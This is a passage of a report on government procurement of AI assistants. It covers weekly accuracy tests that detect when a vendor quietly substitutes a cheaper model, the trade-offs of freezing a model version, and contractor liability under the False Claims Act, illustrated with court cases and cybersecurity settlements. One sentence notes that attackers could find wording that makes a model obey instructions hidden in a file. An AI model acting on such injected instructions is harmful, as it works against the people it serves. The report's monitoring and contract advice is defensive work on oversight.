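| 0.1% | 88.9% | 5% | 14% | 7.3 |

A larger drop is much easier to catch. If accuracy fell by 4 points, even the strictest test would have an 82% chance of detecting it in the first week.

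The agency can do better by repeating the test whenever a score falls below the 5% threshold and raising an alarm only if the second score does too. The chance of a false alarm is then 0.25% each week (0.05 × 0.05), or about 12% over a year. The chance of detecting a 2-point drop in a given week is about 41%. Both rates are better than with the 1% threshold, and if the assistant hasn't changed, the agency has to repeat the test in only about one week in 20.

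To find smaller changes, the agency can average four weeks of scores, which halves the standard deviation to 0.5 points. With a 0.1% threshold, the test would catch a 2-point drop 82% of the time and raise a false alarm in about 1% of years. But it needs four weeks of answers from the changed system, so the weekly test is better for sudden failures and the average is better for slow or slight ones.

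These calculations depend on an accurate starting score. If the agency runs the questions only once at acceptance and the result is 1 point too high, the weekly chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 26%. Ten runs before acceptance would make an error that large very unlikely.

The weekly score won't reveal a substitute that is as accurate as Model A, so the agency should also compare the wording of the saved answers. A confirmed alarm shows that something changed, but not who changed it. If the host's own endpoint still gives good answers to the same requests, the problem is probably in the integrator's software.

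### Freezing a version or taking updates

An agency could require the integrator to keep the accepted version. The acceptance results would then stay relevant for longer, and staff could learn the assistant's weaknesses. This makes sense for work where a small change could affect someone's rights, such as deciding a benefit claim.

But a frozen model also keeps its flaws. If attackers discover wording that makes Model A, version 2, obey instructions hidden in a file, they can use it until someone changes the system. Later versions may also make fewer mistakes. BSA raised a similar concern about another part of the June draft, which would have given the government ownership of custom work, warning that contractors might build separate products for the government and update them less often.

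An agency can freeze a closed model only until the developer retires it, unless the government has negotiated its own copy. It can keep an open-weight model indefinitely, but the agency or its host still has to update the software that runs the model. The Claude faults came from that kind of software, so a frozen model can still start giving worse answers.

The agency can apply different rules to different layers. For the document assistant, it could forbid any change to the model, its precision or its fine-tuning until the new version has passed the acceptance test. It could let the integrator install urgent security fixes to filters and other software immediately, as long as the integrator reports them the same day and the agency reruns its fixed questions. If a fix makes the assistant worse, the agency can decide whether the added security is worth it.

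By default, GSA's clause requires the contractor to permanently delete government data and custom developments after a contract ends. Zava notes that these explicitly include fine-tuned weights and their backups. An agency that may need the old version of an assistant as evidence therefore has to tell the contractor in writing to keep it.

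## Who is liable when the delivered AI is not what was described?

Suppose a host's stored files show that the document assistant ran on a cheaper model than the one in the contract for its first year. The reseller promised the agency Model A, version 2, so it has to fix the problem or give money back. Under contract law, this obligation doesn't usually depend on who was at fault. Whether any firm owes more than that depends mostly on what it knew.

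The main US law on this liability is the False Claims Act, which Congress passed during the Civil War to combat contractor fraud. In *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*, the appeals judge Willett (2026) explains that the government can recover three times its losses, plus civil penalties, from anyone who knowingly presents a false claim for payment or causes someone else to present one. An integrator that never invoices the agency can therefore be liable for false invoices that the reseller sends in good faith.

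The government must prove that a claim was false, that the firm knew it was false, and that the falsehood was material, meaning it could affect payment. To recover triple damages, it must also prove a loss. It has to show only that each of these is more likely than not, a much lower standard than in a criminal trial.

### When an invoice is false

An invoice for "document assistant running on Model A, version 2" is false if the assistant ran on another model, but an invoice that lists only "document assistant, March" is harder to judge.

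The leading decision on such cases is *Universal Health Services, Inc. v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016), which concerned a clinic in Massachusetts. A teenager died after treatment there, and her parents learned that many of the staff lacked the qualifications or supervision that the state's Medicaid rules required. The clinic had billed Medicaid using codes for particular treatments and job titles. Justice Thomas wrote for a unanimous Supreme Court that such a bill can be a misleading half-truth. According to WilmerHale's *Supreme Court Upholds Implied Certification Liability, While Emphasizing Materiality Requirement* (2016), a firm can be liable if its claim makes "specific representations about the goods or services provided" and it knowingly hides its breach of a material requirement.

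The Court did not decide whether every request for payment implies that the seller has kept to the contract. An agency can avoid this argument by requiring each invoice to name the model and version.

### What the seller has to know

Under the act, a firm acts knowingly if it actually knows a claim is false, deliberately avoids finding out, or recklessly disregards the truth. The government doesn't have to prove intent to defraud, but it must show more than an honest mistake or ordinary carelessness.

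The Supreme Court clarified this test in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023). Whistleblowers accused two pharmacy chains of overcharging Medicare and Medicaid by reporting their full retail prices as "usual and customary" when many customers paid less. The chains replied that the phrase was ambiguous and that someone could reasonably have read it their way. The Court held unanimously that the test is what the companies themselves believed when they submitted the claims.

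An integrator could make the pharmacies' argument and say that the words "Model A, version 2" cover a 4-bit copy. If its engineers honestly believed this, it did not knowingly make a false claim. But if one of them had written "the agency would never accept this", an interpretation that its lawyers thought of later would not help the integrator.

### Whether the difference mattered

Escobar also made materiality a demanding test. Commentary on JD Supra, a legal news site, suggests this was partly because the government's lawyer had no good answer to a hypothetical question at the hearing. The lawyer was asked whether, if the government buys health services and requires the provider to use American-made staplers, every bill from a provider with foreign staplers is fraudulent. The Court thought such bills would not all be fraudulent.

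According to the opinion as FindLaw reproduces it, labelling a requirement a "condition of payment" helps the government show that a breach is material but doesn't prove it. Minor breaches are not material, and the fact that the government could have refused to pay if it had known of a breach is not enough to make that breach material.

Delivering the wrong model could be a trivial breach if the substitute does the same work at the same cost. The agency would have a much better case if it had paid more for the promised model, relied on safety tests of that version, or turned down other sellers who offered substitutes. A claim over a quantised copy of the promised model would be harder to pursue unless the contract specified the precision of the weights.

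### How whistleblowers bring cases

A private person can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered. The whistleblower files the case under seal, so only the court and the government know about it. The government then has 60 days, which the court can extend, to investigate and decide whether to take over. If it declines, the whistleblower may continue alone.

The government always keeps some control over a whistleblower's lawsuit. Brook Jackson sued over the conduct of the company that employed her on Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trials. The government first declined to join the case, then intervened to have it dismissed, partly because it conflicted with public-health policy. The Fifth Circuit appeals court upheld the dismissal on 13 November 2026. A whistleblower with good evidence about an AI product could likewise have their case dismissed because the government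 doesn't want it to proceed.

Whistleblowers typically receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered, according to the National Law Review. An engineer who programmed the integrator's router would know that it diverts requests, while an agency might need hundreds of test questions to even suspect it.

Some defendants argue that these suits are unconstitutional because they let private people exercise the president's power to enforce the law. A federal judge in Florida agreed in 2024, but the Eleventh Circuit reversed that ruling on 1 September 2026. Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* explains that the court held only that whistleblowers are not officers whom the government must formally appoint. The court sent the other constitutional arguments back to the Florida judge. Similar challenges are pending in the Third and Fifth Circuits.

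The Supreme Court declined to take up the issue in May 2026, although three justices had said in 2023 that the arguments against such suits were substantial. Four other appeals courts had already rejected at least some of these challenges, according to Seyfarth's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of False Claims Act Qui Tam Provisions* (2026). Whistleblowers can sue for now, and if they lost that right, the government could still bring its own cases but would have to find the evidence some other way.

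### Cybersecurity settlements as a precedent

No court appears to have decided a False Claims Act case about a government contractor that misdescribed its AI. The closest parallels are settlements with contractors that misstated their security or ignored security requirements. An agency usually can't see a contractor's internal network, just as it can't see which model a host is running, so it relies on the seller's reports for both.

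MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, had to score its own security on a scale from −203 to 110. In January 2021 it reported 104. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that the real score was −142, but MORSECORP didn't correct its reported score until June 2023, three months after receiving a subpoena. According to the Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*, the company admitted these facts and also admitted that it had used an outside email host without making sure the host met the government's requirements. An integrator that never checked what its cloud host was running could be in a similar position.

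The case of Guidehouse and its subcontractor, Nan McKay, is closer to a failed acceptance test. They built a website where New Yorkers could apply for federally funded rent relief, and the contract required security testing before launch. The site opened on 1 June 2021, and the state shut it down twelve hours later because some applicants' personal information had appeared online. Both firms admitted that neither had completed the tests and that testing might have prevented the breach, according to the Justice Department's *Consulting Companies to Pay $11.3M for Failing to Comply with Cybersecurity Requirements*.

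Guidehouse remained responsible for the technology even though it left that work to Nan McKay. *Contractors Settle Cyber Fraud Claims Alleging Ignored Security Measures* (Klein, Liu and colleagues, 2024) concludes that contractors need to oversee security work they delegate. Nan McKay also paid, although the testing requirement came from Guidehouse's contract with the state.

Raytheon's settlement involved an internal computer system that it used on 29 defence contracts and subcontracts. The government alleged that the company had no security plan for the system, according to the Justice Department's *Raytheon Companies and Nightwing Group to Pay $8.4M*. Nightwing was also a party to the settlement, although it bought part of the business after the alleged conduct had ended. The largest and most recent of the four settlements below involved ILC Dover and a related company, which allegedly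 kept sensitive data with an outside cloud firm without proper safeguards, as Starks (2026) reports in *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government*.

| Companies | Settlement | Admitted the main facts? | Whistleblower's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORSECORP | $4.6 million | Yes | $851,000 (18.5%) |
| Raytheon and Nightwing | $8.4 million | No | $1,512,000 (18%) |
| Guidehouse and Nan McKay | $11.3 million | Yes | $1,949,250 (17.25%) |
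| ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace | $13 million | No | $2.35 million (18%) |

In at least three of the four cases, the whistleblower was a former employee or a company owned by one. ILC's whistleblower was its former director of cybersecurity.

Smaller suppliers have also had to pay. JD Supra's *The DOJ’s Cyber FCA Playbook Is Working as Enforcement Triples* describes a $421,234 settlement in December 2025 with Swiss Automation, a machining firm that supplied parts to defence contractors. Another recent settlement is closer to substitution because it involved the product itself. Intelligent Waves and its founder agreed to pay $1.95 million over claims that the company knowingly sold unauthorised equipment to the Air Force, according to The Employment Law Group's *Defense Contractor Will Pay $1.95 Million to Settle Claims* (2025).

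Settlements do not bind courts, and companies sometimes settle weak cases to avoid the cost and risk of a trial. These settlements show what the government is willing to pursue, but no judge had to decide whether the security failures were material.

Individuals can also face criminal charges. In December 2025 a grand jury indicted Danielle Hillmer, a former manager at a government contractor. Washington Technology's *US charges former Accenture employee with misleading feds on cloud platform’s security* (2025) identifies the contractor as Accenture Federal Services. Hillmer allegedly said that a cloud platform had security controls it lacked, and told others to hide its true state during tests and demonstrations. The Justice Department's *Senior Manager for Government Contractor Charged in Cybersecurity Fraud Scheme* (2025) lists two counts of wire fraud, one of major government fraud and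 two of obstructing a federal audit. The charges are unproven, and no verdict has been reported.

The closest public dispute about AI itself involves Rhombus Power, which sold the US military software it said could predict events such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In October 2026, POGO's *How DOD Insiders Opened Doors for a Firm Selling ‘Predictive’ AI* drew on military assessments, emails and former employees to report that the firm often failed to deliver what it advertised. A former vice president sued the company in 2026, alleging among other things that it had mishandled classified information to inflate the capabilities of products sold overseas. Rhombus says an outside law firm found nothing to corroborate those allegations. Because the dispute is mostly about how well the software worked, it offers little guidance on who is liable when a seller delivers a different model from the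 one it described.

### If the integrator knowingly serves a cheaper model

In the clearest version of the document assistant case, the integrator tells the reseller that every request goes to Model A, version 2, but secretly sends them all to a cheaper model. The reseller believes this and bills the agency $4 million over a year. The reseller did not act knowingly, but the integrator caused it to present false claims.

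The Supreme Court considered a similar supply chain in *United States v. Bornstein* (1976), where a subcontractor sold falsely branded electron tubes to a company that put them in radio kits for the Army. The Court measured the government's loss as the difference between what the tubes were worth and what they would have been worth had they met the specification.

Suppose that half of the $4 million paid for use of Model A, and the other half for integration work that the integrator did properly. If use of the cheaper model was worth only $500,000, the delivered system was worth $2.5 million:

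| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Value of the system in the contract | $4 million |
| Value of the delivered system | $2.5 million |
| Government's loss | $1.5 million |
| Loss multiplied by three | $4.5 million |
| Penalties for 12 false monthly invoices | About $172,000 to $343,000 |
| Total | About $4.67 million to $4.84 million |

The penalties use the 2025 range of roughly $14,300 to $28,600 per claim, and are a small part of this total because there are only 12 invoices. In health care, where a company may be responsible for a huge number of claims, penalties can make up most of the total. One judgment against the drug company Janssen included over $1.2 billion in penalties and $360 million in triple damages, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Janssen's Appeal of $1.6 Billion False Claims Act Verdict Raises Constitutional Questions*.

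The integrator might argue for fewer penalties. In Bornstein, the Army's contractor sent 35 invoices that included the false tubes, but the Court imposed only three penalties on the subcontractor because it had made three shipments. An integrator that changed its router once could argue it committed one false act. If it also sent the reseller a monthly statement naming Model A, the government would have a good argument for 12 penalties.

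Valuing the loss would probably be harder. The integrator would argue that the cheaper model answered nearly as well, so the agency lost little. The developer's price list would help rebut this because it shows each model's market price. If the router had diverted only 10% of requests, the loss would be about $150,000, or $450,000 after tripling.

The integrator could reduce what it owes by reporting the violation early. The act allows a court to award double damages instead of triple if a firm reports a violation within 30 days of learning about it and before any legal action has begun, and cooperates fully. Here, double damages would save the integrator $1.5 million.

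### If the developer misleads the integrator

In another scenario, the developer of Model A tells the integrator that its endpoint serves version 2, but knowingly serves something cheaper. The integrator and reseller repeat the claim honestly, so neither has defrauded the government. The reseller still owes the agency the product it promised, and can try to recover its costs from the integrator, which can pursue the developer.

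The government could sue the developer directly if the developer caused the false invoices. Courts generally ask whether the false invoices were a foreseeable result of what the firm did. They would be foreseeable if the developer sold a government version of the model or knew that the integrator worked for federal agencies. A developer that lied to what it thought was an ordinary commercial customer would have a better defence under this law, though the integrator could still sue the developer.

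If a test in the fourth month shows the integrator that the endpoint serves the wrong model, and the integrator keeps telling the reseller that nothing is wrong, it becomes responsible for the later invoices too. MORSECORP had a similar problem after its consultant reported the score of −142.

### If the reseller never asked

Suppose instead that the integrator switched models and the reseller never checked. Failing to check is not automatically fraud. If the reseller received a plausible product description and had no reason to doubt it, the reseller was at most careless.

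The seller would be much more exposed to liability if it had warning signs, such as the integrator refusing to name the host or an employee pointing out that the price was too low to cover the use of Model A. The SuperValu opinion describes deliberate ignorance as being aware of a substantial risk that a statement is false and intentionally avoiding steps to check it. A manager who writes "let's not ask, we'd have to tell the agency" fits that description fairly closely.

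A reseller that never thought about the risk is a harder case. The Supreme Court left open whether a firm that fails to notice an obvious danger can be reckless under the act. The government also may not be able to prove a company's knowledge by combining facts that separate employees innocently held. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. rejected that approach in *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010).

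The reseller can also be liable for a false certification of its own. If it certifies that it verified the model with the host but knows it never contacted the host, it has lied about the check, even if it believes the model is the right one. The agency would still have to show that the check mattered to payment.

### Three defences a seller might raise

"Best efforts" wording, like that in GSA's AI clause, can help an honest reseller, because one with a record of sensible checks would be hard to call reckless. But it also gives the agency a separate complaint against a reseller that made no effort, even if the model was correct. Nor does it necessarily weaken other promises. If the order specifies Model A, version 2, delivering another model breaches the order however hard the reseller tried, unless the order makes that a best-efforts promise too.

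Commercial terms can limit a seller's liability. An integrator that reserves the right to use "Model A or a comparable model" makes no false statement by using a comparable one. The traditional federal terms for commercial products generally protect the contractor from paying for indirect losses caused by defects in accepted items. If an AI assistant invented a court ruling that led an agency to decide a hundred cases wrongly, the agency might recover part of the price but not the cost of reopening those cases. None of these terms protects a seller that lies about which model it used.

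The government's own payments can be the most damaging evidence against its claim. Under Escobar, full payment despite "actual knowledge" of a breach is very strong evidence that the requirement was not material. It may also suggest that the seller wasn't hiding anything. Suspicion is not actual knowledge, though. An alarm from a weekly test that gives several false alarms a year doesn't establish that the agency knew the integrator had switched models, but a host's log showing the wrong model on every request probably does.

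An agency may have good reasons to keep using a product after learning of a breach, especially if staff depend on it and a replacement would take months. It should object in writing, say that it isn't giving up its claims, and withhold the disputed part of the payment where the contract allows. If it keeps paying in full for six months without objecting, a court may reasonably conclude that it didn't care which model it received.

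### What the agency can do under the contract

Contract remedies are usually quicker than a fraud case, and the agency doesn't have to prove what anyone knew. The whistleblower suit against Raytheon dated from 2021 and ended in 2025. The main alternatives under traditional federal rules are:

| Remedy | When it is available | What it achieves | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection | Before acceptance, or later for hidden defects or fraud | The contractor must correct the product or go unpaid | Staff may lose the assistant in the meantime |
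| Refund or lower price | When the product doesn't match the contract | The agency recovers the difference, here $1.5 million | The two sides may disagree about its value |
| Termination for cause | After a serious breach | The agency leaves the contract and may recover the extra cost of a replacement | If the breach doesn't justify it, the agency may have to pay for work already done |
| Exclusion from future contracts | After fraud or a seriously poor record | Agencies generally avoid the firm for up to three years | It returns no money, and fewer sellers remain |

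The first three remedies apply to the reseller, because only the reseller has a contract with the agency. In the case of the dishonest integrator, an innocent reseller is therefore held liable first. Exclusion can apply to the integrator directly, because the government can bar a firm from subcontracts as well as contracts.

A refund doesn't end the fraudulent firm's liability. Bornstein held that courts should multiply the government's loss before subtracting money it has already recovered. If the loss was $1.5 million and the reseller has repaid all of it, the integrator still owes $3 million plus penalties. Subtracting the refund first would have left no loss to triple.

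For an honest mistake, a refund is usually the sensible remedy, as when Deloitte repaid the last instalment of its fee in Australia. The agency can make a refund easier by agreeing on a price for substitution before it signs. The contract might reduce each month's bill by a set amount for every thousand requests that went to an unapproved model. Courts generally enforce such terms if the amount is a reasonable estimate of the loss and not a punishment. The agency would then need the routing log to calculate the refund, but it wouldn't have to prove what the cheaper model's answers were worth.
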